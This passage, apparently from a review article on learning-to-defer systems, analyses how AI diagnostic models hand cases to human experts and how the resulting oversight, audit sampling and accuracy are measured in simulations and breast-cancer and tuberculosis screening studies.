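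In less clear-cut cases, Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires either independent errors or data on how the two parties' answers relate to each other and to the truth. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used such data to learn how much weight to give each answer. In one task, people and three versions of Llama 2, an older language model, had to tell real neuroscience abstracts from versions with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the human experts, yet adding a human improved every team of models. The benefit was no longer reliable when the method ignored how confident the humans and models were in their answers. The researchers chose models only a little better than people, and they expect the benefit to shrink as models improve.

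### Errors that the expert shares

It is optimistic to assume that the model and the radiologist make independent errors on the same image, since a tumour that is hard for one to see may also be hard for the other. Suppose the expert still makes 32 errors on the 800 clear scans, but more of them fall on scans the model gets wrong.

| Model's errors that the expert also makes | Disagreements | Model's errors she can catch |
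|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (independent errors) | 39 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 32 | 4 |
| 8 | 24 | 0 |

Her accuracy is 96% in every row. In the last row, she still disagrees with the model on 24 scans, but the model is right on all of them, so even a perfect third judge would find no model errors to correct among them. A hospital that knows only each reader's accuracy cannot tell which row describes its own scans.

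*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured the overlap using photographs of everyday objects blurred by visual noise. It compared the answers and confidence of 145 people with those of five image classifiers. The estimated correlation between a person and a classifier was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two classifiers. A person and a classifier together could outperform two people or two classifiers, but only if their accuracies were fairly close. The higher the correlation, the closer their accuracies usually had to be.

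These correlations describe the scores underlying people's and classifiers' answers, so they only roughly indicate how often errors coincide. If the clear scans' difficulty for the model and for the expert followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.4, the expert would catch about 6 of the model's 8 errors. At 0.7, she would catch 3 or 4. The figures for mammograms could be quite different.

The overlap may also grow. *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles*, an article on combining human and computer forecasts, argues informally that as algorithms use more of the information that people use, their predictions will become both more accurate and more like people's. Human judgment would then add little on typical cases. The article considers unusual cases separately because past data may not apply to them.

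### A better model that defers nothing

Now suppose the developers improve the model's accuracy from 80% to 92% on ambiguous scans and from 60% to 80% on hard ones. The expert is still at 90% and 75%, so the model is more accurate on all three types of scan and the rule defers nothing.

| | Original model with deferral | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Scans deferred | 200 | 0 |
| Scans right | 964.5 | 970 |
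| Total errors | 35.5 | 30 |
| Model errors that no expert sees | 8 | 30 |

By the standard loss, the new system is better and the expert can add nothing. But the number of model errors that no expert sees has nearly quadrupled. If the expert read all 1,000 scans and her errors were independent, she would disagree with the model on about 81 and be right on 26 of those. A third judge who settled every disagreement correctly could then raise the number of scans read correctly from 970 to 996.

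Most of that gain comes from the 200 ambiguous and hard scans, where she could catch about 18 of the model's 22 errors. Catching each error there takes about 13 readings, including the third judge's, compared with 109 on clear scans. So the best scans for her to check are the ones the old system deferred and the new one keeps. In simulations on stored cases, deferral also could not improve some tuberculosis systems.

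### When AI alone does best

If people can add information even to a model more accurate than they are, it is less obvious why decisions would ever be most accurate without them. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study this in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, using a mathematical model of a person who sees an AI's recommendation on every case. They compare the person's average error when she sees the recommendations with her average error working alone and with the AI's. They don't include learning to defer, but the comparison is relevant to whether a person should be involved in every case.

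In their model, the person and the AI each draw on a set of clues. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If she combines the information perfectly, she takes from the AI only the clues she lacks. Relying on the AI alone is then never the best choice, because she always adds something.

The result changes if the expert treats the AI's recommendation as independent evidence when it is not, a mistake called correlation neglect. In the paper's example, a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, while two independent flags mean 83.1%. But if both flags come from the same shadow on the same scan, the second adds almost no information, and the doctor would be badly wrong to believe the 83.1%.

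The mathematical model measures information by its precision, which is higher when estimates are less spread out. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's information and τ_A that of the AI's. With *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A, the average squared errors are

AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)

person who neglects overlap: 1 / *T* + 2λτ_A / *T*²

The second term in the lower formula is the penalty for overlap, and it disappears when λ is zero. With τ₀ and τ_H both set to 1, as in the paper's charts, the formulas give these ranges for τ_A:

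| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

The more the AI's information overlaps with the expert's, the less the AI has to improve before it does better without her. In this model, automation improves accuracy only because of the way people use the AI's advice. Training or a display that separates new information from old would therefore raise the threshold for automation. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's score also avoids counting the same evidence twice, although a third judge who sees both answers could still count it twice. The model doesn't account for the person's time, so a health service might automate below the threshold to reduce the number of scans radiologists read.

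### Selective feedback

Learning when to trust the expert over the model requires cases that both have answered, but once a deferral system is running, the expert no longer answers the cases the system keeps. Suppose a new scanner lowers the model's accuracy on clear scans from 99% to 95% but leaves the model's scores unchanged. The model now makes 40 errors on 800 clear scans instead of 8. The expert is 96% accurate on these scans, so the rule should start deferring them. But the new expert answers all come from the ambiguous and hard scans, where nothing has changed, so retraining the rule on them would give no reason to defer the clear ones.

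Some research assumes more feedback than this. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), the system learns the result of whichever option it chose, even when it answered the case itself. Screening programmes soon get that information about women the model recalls, but not about those it clears.

The same gap affects the system's information about the expert. Mou and colleagues built a system to follow changes in an expert's accuracy, but it can check whether she was right only on cases it deferred. Between deferrals it relies on the last result. If it stops deferring because she seems tired, it gets no evidence that she has recovered.

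Selective feedback can also make an early mistake permanent. Suppose the model is right on 80% of a certain type of case, and the rule stops sending that type to experts once the model's estimated accuracy exceeds 90%. The model has a 33% chance of being right on all of the first five cases an expert reviews. The estimate is then 100%, so the reviews stop and the system gets no further answers that could correct it. An estimate that is too low does less lasting harm, because the system keeps deferring those cases and learning from the experts' answers.

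*To Defer or Not to Defer?* tests a remedy on small language models that can answer questions or pass them to a queue of experts. Each model answers a question 20 times, and its confidence is the share of answers that agree. Even when all 20 answers to a medical exam question agreed, one model was right only 79% of the time and another 68%, so the system has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence.

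The proposed rule uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, at the low end of what the evidence allows. This estimate starts at zero, which favours deferral until enough expert answers arrive, though the rule also takes queue length into account. The researchers compared it with a rule that used the plain average, measuring each rule's regret, which is how much worse it did than the best possible policy. After 100,000 medical questions with the more accurate of those two models, regret was about 100 for the cautious rule and 2,237 for the plain average. On a set of mathematics problems with another model, the plain average's regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across runs and tended to be highest in the runs that deferred least.

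Even with the cautious rule, saving experts' time means learning less from them. Halfway through a test on school mathematics problems, the rule had collected 9,901 expert answers about a weaker model but only 2,649 about a stronger one, which needed less help. Congestion also reduces the number of expert answers. When the researchers raised the penalty for keeping a question waiting from 0.005 to 0.5, the share of questions deferred fell from 49.6% to 22.9%, and the number of expert answers fell from about 25,000 to 11,000.

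In another test, an expert review cost 3 and a wrong answer cost 2, so the rule deferred nothing. The model was right on 67.8% of questions, and no expert saw its errors. The extra cost compared with the best possible policy was zero, because that policy would not have deferred anything either. The method also assumes that experts are always right and that the model's accuracy at each confidence level never changes. If accuracy fell at a level where the rule had stopped deferring cases, the system could not detect the drop because it would get no new expert answers at that level.

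Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, consider a similar shortage of reviewers. They cite 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. Their system sends some posts to reviewers mainly because the answers will improve later decisions. These posts go to the front of the queue, but only one can be waiting at a time. They prefer this to reserving a fixed share of reviewers' time for labelling, because a fixed share wastes capacity when the number of posts rises and falls.

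*The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) studies a medical version of the problem. Patients arrive one at a time, and the hospital either predicts whether each has a disease or pays for a test that reveals the answer. The paper's method keeps the overall error rate below a chosen limit with high probability. It uses more tests than a fully informed hospital would need, but the excess grows only with the square root of the number of patients, so four times as many patients require about twice as many extra tests.

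The fully informed hospital would test only borderline patients. The method assumes that risk follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, so it can fit the curve to the patients it tests and infer everyone else's risk. If an unusual group of patients had a higher risk than the curve predicts, and the method rated them all as very low risk, it might never test the patients whose results could show that the curve was wrong.

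### Audit samples

An audit sample can reveal such errors without assuming a curve. The programme draws kept cases at random, whatever their scores, and has an expert read them. If the new scanner reduced the model's accuracy on clear scans to 95%, an audit of 5% of them would include about 20 errors for every 10,000 scans of all kinds, compared with 4 before. When the expert disagrees with the model, the case should go to a third judge, because she is less accurate than the model on clear scans and treating her answers as final would add errors.

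An audit that finds no misses also limits how high the miss rate is likely to be. If the model misses disease in a share *p* of the cases it clears, the chance that *n* audited cases contain no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if a perfect auditor finds no misses in *n* cases, the programme can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 audited cases with no misses.

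The audit may have to be larger even if the model meets the target. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, a sample of 3,000 has a 78% chance of containing at least one miss. With one miss, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the programme needs about 4,700 cases to keep the limit below 1 in 1,000.

A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 cleared scans can also leave a large share of cancers undetected. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, 500 of whom have cancer, and the model clears 70,000. At that rate, it would miss 70 cancers, or 14% of the total. To show that the model misses no more than 10, the programme would have to audit about 21,000 of the cleared scans without finding a missed cancer, which would use up much of the time automation was meant to save.

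An overall average can hide a problem in a small group. If 1% of cleared scans come from a new machine, a sample of 3,000 cleared scans will include only about 30 from that machine. Finding no misses among those 30 shows only that the machine's miss rate is below about 10%. The programme can sample extra cases from that machine, but it has to know which groups to check.

All these figures assume that the auditor recognises every cancer that the model missed. If she recognises only a share *s* of them (her sensitivity), an audit of *n* readings that finds no cancers shows only that the miss rate is below about 3/(*s* × *n*). Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 then takes 4,000 readings at a sensitivity of 75%, and 12,000 at 25%, instead of 3,000. The relevant sensitivity is for cancers that the model has already missed. It may be much lower than her usual figure if she and the model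 tend to overlook the same tumours, and if she overlooks every tumour that the model does, an audit of any size will find nothing.

False alarms create more work. An auditor with a specificity of 96% would flag about 120 of 3,000 healthy scans, and someone would have to resolve each one before the programme could conclude that the audit had found no missed cancers. Later diagnoses can reveal cancers that both the model and the auditor missed, but these may take two years or more to arrive, and the model continues to clear scans in the meantime.

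## Benchmark tests with simulated experts

Researchers usually test a deferral method on a public dataset that comes with correct answers. They train a model on part of the data, pair it with an expert, and measure how often the combined system is right on the rest. The expert is usually a program or a set of answers people gave when they labelled the data, and rarely a person who answers the deferred cases during the test. Researchers use these substitutes because, as *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* points out, existing methods tend to need a human answer for every training case, and most public datasets don't have one.

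The simplest simulated expert answers correctly with a preset probability, which sometimes differs by class, as in Verma and Nalisnick's test. Researchers plot the system's accuracy against its coverage, the share of cases the model keeps. The expert answers every case at 0% coverage, and the model answers every case at 100%. Dividing the cases between them is worthwhile if accuracy at some intermediate coverage is higher than at either end.

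### Biased and inconsistent decision-makers

In the experiments that introduced learning to defer, Madras and colleagues used separately trained neural networks to simulate human decision-makers. They used two datasets. The task with COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants, was to predict who would reoffend. With Heritage Health, which contains insurance records, it was to predict whether a patient had other serious illnesses.

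Each simulated decision-maker had one piece of information that the model lacked. For patients, it was their main medical condition. For defendants, it was whether they later committed a violent offence, which no judge could know in advance because it is part of the outcome. With this information, the decision-makers misjudged 24% of defendants and 16% of patients, compared with 29% and 21% for an ordinary model.

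The researchers measured unfairness by how much the rates of false positives and false negatives differed between black and other defendants, or between patients over and under 70. They created a highly biased decision-maker by rewarding the network for making these differences larger. The deferral system partly compensated for this bias by deferring the two groups' cases at different rates and changing how much it deferred overall. It balanced accuracy and fairness better than a system with a reject option. Training it required data on each person's group and the correct outcome.

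The researchers made another decision-maker inconsistent by reversing 30% of its answers about younger defendants or male patients, which left it less accurate overall than the model. The best deferral systems still beat both the model and the decision-maker, because they deferred more of the cases on which the decision-maker was reliable. The most accurate systems also performed best when each system was judged on the subgroup it served worst, so they did not gain overall accuracy by serving that subgroup less well.

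### Experts whose accuracy drifts

These simulated experts never get tired, and ordinary deferral systems treat an expert's accuracy as constant. Mou and colleagues built two systems that can adjust when accuracy changes. One learns a separate deferral score for each position in a working session. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which keeps a summary of earlier cases. For each new case, the network receives the case and whether the expert was right on the last deferred case whose result is known.

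Adjusting for drift helps only if the drift changes whether the expert or the model is more likely to be right. If the expert stays better or stays worse than the model on a type of case all day, the best choice for that type doesn't change.

The first of three tasks was to classify the photographs in CIFAR-10. The drift came from CIFAR-10H, a record of 2,571 online workers who each labelled 200 of these images in order. For 18 workers, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session, and half of them had passed the dataset's attention checks. Mou and colleagues chose three of these 18 workers and smoothed each one's record into an accuracy curve of 50 steps. A simulated expert followed each curve, with the same chance of being right on every image at a given step.

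| | Worker 454 | Worker 1004 | Worker 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of accuracy | Nearly perfect for about 120 images, then collapses | Brief lapse, then recovers | Improves, then declines late and partly recovers |
| Ordinary deferral | 90.38% | 91.51% | 93.93% |
| Separate score for each step | 93.83% | 93.52% | 94.86% |
| Recurrent network | 93.70% | 93.66% | 94.84% |
| Recurrent network, results every 10 steps | 93.49% | 93.64% | 94.84% |
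| Recurrent network, no results | 93.34% | 93.62% | 94.80% |

The recurrent network gained 3.32, 2.15 and 0.92 points over ordinary deferral. Most of this came from learning in advance when each expert tended to fail, since withholding every result lowered the gain by at most 0.36 points. Each expert followed the same curve in training and testing, so the position in the session already provided most of the information that the results could add.

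Late results did more harm than wrong ones. For worker 454, immediate results improved performance by 0.36 points. The gain fell to 0.27 points when the researchers reversed 30% of the results at random. It fell to 0.15 when the results instead arrived every 10 steps, because old results describe the expert's earlier performance.

Knowing the results helped more when the expert departed from the learned curve. When worker 454's accuracy dropped by a further 15 points for five steps, knowing the results added 0.58 points during the drop. Even so, the recurrent network's lead over ordinary deferral shrank from 3.33 to 2.43 points for worker 454 and from 0.90 to 0.15 for worker 54. The network fell 1.58 points behind ordinary deferral when the researchers extended worker 54's session by 10 steps and made her 10 points less accurate than at the end of the original session. The system with a separate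 score for each step reused its last score for the added steps and stayed slightly ahead of ordinary deferral.

Mou and colleagues also replayed the workers' real answers. The recurrent network's gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last could be due to chance. Its overall accuracy was lower than in the simulation for worker 454 (91.5% instead of 93.7%) and worker 1004 (90.8% instead of 93.7%), but higher for worker 54 (96.1% instead of 94.8%). Accuracy may have been lower for the first two because real people find some images harder than others, and may struggle with the same ones as the model. With only 200 answers per worker, the differences could also be noise.

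#### A radiologist's working week

The second task was to decide whether each of 14 findings was present in images from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. The pattern of drift came from a study that compared 117,402 draft reports by radiologists in training with the final versions after a senior colleague's review. The similarity between the two versions fell during each day but partly recovered around midday, with less recovery towards the end of the week.

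Because the pattern measured similarity between reports rather than accuracy, Mou and colleagues rescaled it to run from 69.5% to 88.5%, a range they took from three radiologists' results on CheXpert. The resulting drift was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they doubled the differences between days and multiplied the differences within a day by six for radiologists in general and by three for emergency department radiologists. In the general version, the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 50% (chance level) to 100%.

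Mou and colleagues measured performance by the probability that an X-ray with a finding gets a higher score than one without it. With a separate model for each weekday, the recurrent network raised this probability from 0.792 to 0.836 in the general version and from 0.774 to 0.806 in the emergency version. The largest gains were on findings the model detected poorly, such as fractures. They call this a stress test, and it shows that the system can follow an expert who changes a great deal. But it gives little reason to expect the same gains with real radiologists, because the system had nothing to adjust to under the more realistic curve.

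The third task was to sort 24,783 tweets, grouped in sequences of ten, into hate speech, merely offensive language and neither. The researchers simulated experts with three accuracy curves: a steady fall from 100% to 55%, a short warm-up followed by fatigue, and improvement with practice from 65%. Each curve crosses the model's accuracy of about 88% at least once. The recurrent network beat ordinary deferral by 1.35, 1.33 and 0.88 points, respectively.

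In all these tests, the system tends to keep more cases as the expert gets worse. This raises accuracy, but the expert also sees fewer of the model's answers on days when she is tired. Mou and colleagues warn that this can reduce oversight if the model is wrong. They recommend letting experts override the model, which would require showing them the cases the system keeps.

### When deferring causes the fatigue

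In Mou and colleagues' simulations, the expert's accuracy changes with time, however many cases the system sends her. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, made it depend on the number of cases she has already received. Their simulated expert improves briefly as she warms up and then declines according to

accuracy = b + (p − b) / (1 + exp(k(n − m)))

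Here *n* is the number of cases deferred so far, *p* is her peak accuracy, *b* is the lowest level she approaches, *m* is the point at which she is halfway between them, and *k* sets how steep the decline is. With one of the paper's example curves and a session of 100 cases, her accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at nearly 100% after 5 deferred cases, and falls to 85% after about 38 and 73% after 60.

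Sending the expert a moderately hard case now therefore makes her less accurate on a harder one later, which the ordinary rule doesn't take into account. Zhang and colleagues' system, FALCON, uses reinforcement learning. It works through many simulated sessions and adjusts its choices to get the most answers right over a whole session, while keeping the share of deferred cases within set limits. It tracks fatigue by counting the cases it has sent, not by using the expert's results, so it would treat an expert who arrived tired as fresh.

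Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four image datasets, with a different fatigue curve in each session. They averaged accuracy over all levels of coverage. FALCON beat the next-best method by 3.0 points on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and by between 0.9 and 1.5 points on the other datasets. They also used CIFAR-100 to test experts who tired at different speeds, without retraining the systems for each one:

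| Simulated expert | Best older method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays above 80% | 77.25 | 79.70 |
| Normal fatigue | 71.56 | 76.20 |
| Rapid fatigue | 67.49 | 71.68 |

Dividing the cases between expert and model did better than using either alone when the simulated experts tired, but not when the expert's accuracy stayed above 80%. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that deferral is valuable under realistic conditions, but the size of the advantage depends on how much fatigue they built into the simulation. In the main CIFAR-100 test, an expert who classified all 200 images in a session would end it at 40% to 50% accuracy, so giving some of the images to a model that is right 65% of the time was bound to help.

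To check the curves against real behaviour, Zhang and colleagues used a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. They applied this decline to a simulated expert on images of colon tissue, and FALCON again did best. They acknowledge that they tested no real people and that their model does not account for some cases being more tiring than others.

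Mou and colleagues borrowed the shape of Zhang and colleagues' curve for one of their tweet experiments, but they compared their systems only with ordinary deferral, so their results don't show whether it is better to follow an expert's recent answers or to count her cases. Combining the two might work better than either, since a system could use the count to anticipate fatigue before any errors appear and the answers to detect fatigue that has other causes.

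### Passing on reasons with the case

The methods described so far send the expert a case without explanation. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, propose guided deferral, in which a language model also gives the expert its reasoning. Their system reads radiologists' written reports on scans of the lower spine and decides whether each report describes a narrowing at a particular place. With each decision, it gives a probability, the best reason to think the narrowing is present and the best reason to think it is absent.

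A small classifier computes another probability from the language model's internal activity. The system defers the cases where this probability is closest to 50%. This method resembles the older reject option more than it resembles learning to defer.

Strong and colleagues tried the system on 20 biomedical researchers who were not spine specialists. Each answered the 30 most uncertain of 540 test questions. When an answer differed from the model's, the participant saw the model's reasoning and could change the answer or keep it. Every participant became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. Whether they changed their answers also depended on whether the model was right, so they were not just accepting its answers.

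The design makes it hard to tell whether participants were helped by the model's reasons or just by learning that it disagreed with them, because they learned both at once and no group was told only of the disagreement. Participants also got no second look at questions that they and the model both got wrong. They answered before seeing the guidance, which kept their first judgment independent. A hospital that showed the reasoning at the outset would lose that independence, and the pilot study doesn't show how well people would judge the cases then.

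### Another AI model as the expert

In some recent papers, the "expert" is a second AI model. *L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026) pairs a small language model trained on medical text with GPT-5-nano, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The small model answers first. A simple statistical model then predicts whether that answer is wrong, using the small model's confidence and features of the text, such as the phrase "caused by". If an error seems likely enough, GPT-5-nano answers instead.

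One task was to find sentences that report a drug's harmful side effects. Kondadadi and Ortega scored systems by F1, which combines the share of flagged sentences that are correct with the share of true reports found. The small model scored 0.911 and GPT-5-nano 0.765, but deferring 7% of sentences to GPT-5-nano raised the score to 0.928. GPT-5-nano raised more false alarms but missed fewer side effects. A simpler rule, deferring whenever the small model's confidence was below 95%, scored 0.921. Kondadadi and Ortega caution that differences below 0.01 may not be significant on samples this small.

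Madras and colleagues had already used an inconsistent decision-maker that was less accurate than the model it worked with, although Kondadadi and Ortega present the use of an expert who is weaker overall as a departure from earlier work on deferral to humans.

The other task was to use hospital discharge notes to classify how well treatments had worked. GPT-5-nano was the stronger model here, scoring 0.967 against 0.887, and deferring 16.8% of cases to it raised the score to 0.980. The correct answers came from two larger language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, and the researchers kept only the cases on which the two agreed, about 84% of the total. A human specialist checked 139 of the labels and agreed with all of them. Still, dropping the disputed cases probably made the test easier, and it may have favoured GPT-5-nano if the same cases tend to be easy for different language models.

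Deferring to another AI model can save money and improve accuracy. It also avoids some practical problems of working with people, such as fatigue, and an operator could cheaply run the second model on a random sample of the cases the first model kept. But no person is involved in the decision, so this leaves open whether people can still catch the system's mistakes.

### What stand-ins for experts can show

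In a simulation, researchers set the expert's accuracy themselves, so they know which cases the system should defer and can check whether it does, which they could not do in a hospital. For example, when Mou and colleagues' simulated expert became less accurate, their system kept more cases, as it should. Researchers can also repeat a test thousands of times and change one thing at a time, such as the delay before results arrive.

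The results depend heavily on how researchers build the simulated expert. *DeferredSeg* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that outlines organs and tumours on scans and can defer individual pixels to an expert. The researchers create synthetic experts by setting how accurate each one is on the inside of the organ, the background and the boundary. With one such expert, the standard measure of overlap with the correct outline of liver tumours rose from 59% to 91%. But all three synthetic experts are more accurate on the boundary than on the inside, although boundaries are often the most ambiguous part of a scan. Real clinicians might therefore add much less in the places where the model needs help.

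Using clinicians' stored answers avoids inventing accuracies for the simulated experts, but it can mean that clinicians are scored partly against their own answers. Tian and colleagues also tested their system with outlines that clinicians had drawn earlier. On two of the datasets, the correct outline was a consensus that included the same clinicians' work. On a third, they avoided this overlap by using some clinicians as experts and others to establish the correct outline.

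Simulated experts are especially uninformative about the checking role. In Mou and colleagues' main tests and in Zhang and colleagues', the expert is equally likely to be right on every image. An expert set to 90% accuracy would therefore catch about 90% of the model's errors on kept cases, however subtle they were. For a real expert, that share depends on how often she and the model are wrong on the same cases, and measuring this requires people's answers on cases the model would keep. The replayed answers of the CIFAR-10H workers could have provided a small sample, but Mou and colleagues used them only to measure the whole system's accuracy.

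Simulated experts also don't react to being part of a deferral system. A radiologist who knows that software has already removed the easy scans might read the rest more carefully, or call back more women because she expects to find more cancers. She might also lose practice at recognising normal scans. Researchers can use stored readings from real clinicians to measure how often clinicians' mistakes coincide with the model's, but those clinicians made their decisions before software was choosing which cases they saw.

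## Simulations on stored clinical cases

Hospitals and screening programmes keep old scans, the radiologists' decisions about them, and records of which patients turned out to have the disease. Researchers can use these records to estimate how a deferral system would have performed. They run the model on every scan and apply the deferral rule to determine which cases would have gone to a radiologist. They use the radiologist's original decision for those cases and the model's answer for the rest, then compare these answers with the true outcomes.

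When a simulation uses stored scans, radiologists have already read all of them, including those the system would have cleared, so researchers can count how many of the model's mistakes the radiologists caught.

In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019) ran an early replay of this kind on about 2,650 mammography exams, a quarter of them with cancer, and more than 28,000 readings by 101 radiologists. An AI system scored each exam from 1 to 10. To simulate clearing the low-scoring exams, the researchers changed every radiologist's rating of those exams to the lowest possible one and left the other ratings unchanged. Clearing exams with scores of 5 and below would have removed 47% of the exams from the radiologists' workload, but those exams contained 7% of the cancers. Clearing only scores of 1 and 2 would have removed 17% of the exams,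 with 1% of the cancers.

Even when the system cleared 47% of exams, the radiologists' average ability to rank exams with cancer above exams without it hardly changed, because clearing exams also removed some of their false alarms. A measure that combines missed cancers and false alarms can stay about the same while the system clears exams with cancers that a radiologist would have found.

### How CoDoC estimates the clinician's advantage

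Dvijotham and colleagues built CoDoC, the Google system that defers scans with middling scores, to work with diagnostic models that a hospital can't alter. Some of these models were approved by regulators in a fixed form, and others have workings that their makers keep private. CoDoC learns which range of scores to defer from past cases, using the model's scores, the clinicians' readings and the outcomes.

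Threshold search is a simple way to find the deferral band from such data. It tries many pairs of cut-offs and keeps the pair that works best on past cases. This can fail on small samples. Suppose that every case the clinician got right and the model got wrong has a score between 0.35 and 0.60, and that the nearest cases that only the model got right have scores of 0.20 and 0.80. Any lower cut-off between 0.20 and 0.35 then gives the same result, as does any upper cut-off between 0.60 and 0.80. The sample provides no basis for choosing among these pairs, but the choice could make a large difference to future patients.

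CoDoC uses kernel density estimation, which replaces each past case with a small bump centred on its score and adds up the bumps to make a smooth curve. It needs four curves: one each for the diseased patients whom the clinician flagged, the diseased patients she passed, the healthy patients she flagged and the healthy patients she passed. Developers also choose a weight λ between 0 and 1 for sensitivity, which leaves 1 − λ for specificity. At a score *z* low enough for the model to call the scan normal, the clinician's advantage is

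λ · p(z, clinician flags | disease) − (1 − λ) · p(z, clinician flags | no disease)

The first term is her gain from flagging diseased patients whom the model would miss. The second is her loss from flagging healthy patients whom the model would pass. At scores where the model calls the scan abnormal, she gains by passing healthy patients and loses by passing diseased ones:

(1 − λ) · p(z, clinician passes | no disease) − λ · p(z, clinician passes | disease)

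CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is above zero. Because the curves are smooth, the advantage crosses zero at definite scores, which become the edges of the deferral band. Developers set the amount of smoothing by testing on held-out cases. CoDoC and threshold search gave nearly identical results with large samples, but CoDoC did better on an American dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from.

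CoDoC calculates the advantage by subtracting the clinician's false alarms from the errors she would catch, so it may clear scans on which she would have found cancers. Suppose the lowest-scoring scans include 2% of all cancers and 60% of all healthy scans, and that a radiologist would flag half of those cancers and 3% of those healthy scans. Deferring the whole group would raise sensitivity by 1 percentage point and lower specificity by 1.8 points. CoDoC clears the group if the weights are equal but defers it if λ is 0.8.

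### CoDoC in breast screening

The British test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months of the scan. This long follow-up includes many tumours that nobody found at the time, so sensitivities are low for both people and AI.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
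| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

Deferring to double reading cut the radiologists' work by 66% and found about as many cancers as double reading alone. Dvijotham and colleagues reported 25% fewer false positives, although the reduction calculated from the specificities in the table is about 20%. With settings that favoured sensitivity, the same arrangement raised sensitivity to 71.0% and lowered specificity to 95.1%. It found about 14 more cancers than double reading and produced about 250 more false positives.

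Deferring to one reader saved much more time, since that reader read only 15% of the scans. Dvijotham and colleagues describe this version as more accurate than double reading, but it found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers while raising about 100 fewer false alarms. Their statistical test counted sensitivity as no worse even if it fell by up to 5 points. A programme that gives missed cancers more weight might not accept this version.

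CoDoC with double reading missed about 131 cancers, but its sensitivity doesn't show how many of them were on the two-thirds of scans that nobody would have read.

At NYU Langone Health in New York, Dvijotham and colleagues used a diagnostic model from different developers. CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, while reducing their reading by 53%. The recall rate would have fallen from 159 to 88 per 1,000 women. However, the test set included only about 30 exams with cancer, so finding or missing one more would change sensitivity by over 3 points. The records also listed a woman as having cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days. A scan with a tumour that the radiologist overlooked could easily be recorded as healthy, and clearing it would then count as correct.

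The diagnostic model had not been trained on the population of an American community screening centre, and it was less accurate there than in Britain. The developers left the model unchanged and fitted only the deferral rule to local records. CoDoC could then raise sensitivity from the radiologists' 50.0% to 56.9% at a similar specificity, or specificity from 88.0% to 91.2% at the same sensitivity. Radiologists would have read only about half of the scans.

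A hospital also needs the rule to work for radiologists whose past readings were not used to train it. Dvijotham and colleagues examined the results for each of these radiologists in the British test and found that CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every one. Sensitivity rose by an average of 5.4 points and specificity by 0.9.

The British model raised many more false alarms than the first reader on scans of women over 70. CoDoC had no information about age, but it recovered much of the lost specificity by deferring more of these women's scans. It did so because many of the affected scans had scores within the deferral band. If a model scored a group's cancers close to zero, the same rule would clear them instead of deferring them to a reader.

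### Tuberculosis systems that gained nothing

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays of 23,954 people who attended three tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Radiologists and five commercial AI systems had each judged from the X-rays who needed an Xpert test, which detects the bacterium's genetic material in sputum. Everyone in the study had the test, so the record of who had tuberculosis did not depend on how the radiologists or the AI systems had read the X-rays.

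The radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%. All five AI systems performed better overall, though systems 2 and 3 were only slightly better at the settings shown here.

| System | AI alone: sensitivity, specificity | With CoDoC: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9%, 65.6% | 90.5%, 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5%, 62.5% | 89.3%, 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
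| 4 | 91.9%, 67.9% | 90.6%, 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

Deferring some cases to radiologists improved systems 1 to 3, even though the radiologists were less accurate than those systems. CoDoC sent them between a quarter and a third of the X-rays and reduced false positives by between 5% and 15%, with almost no loss of sensitivity.

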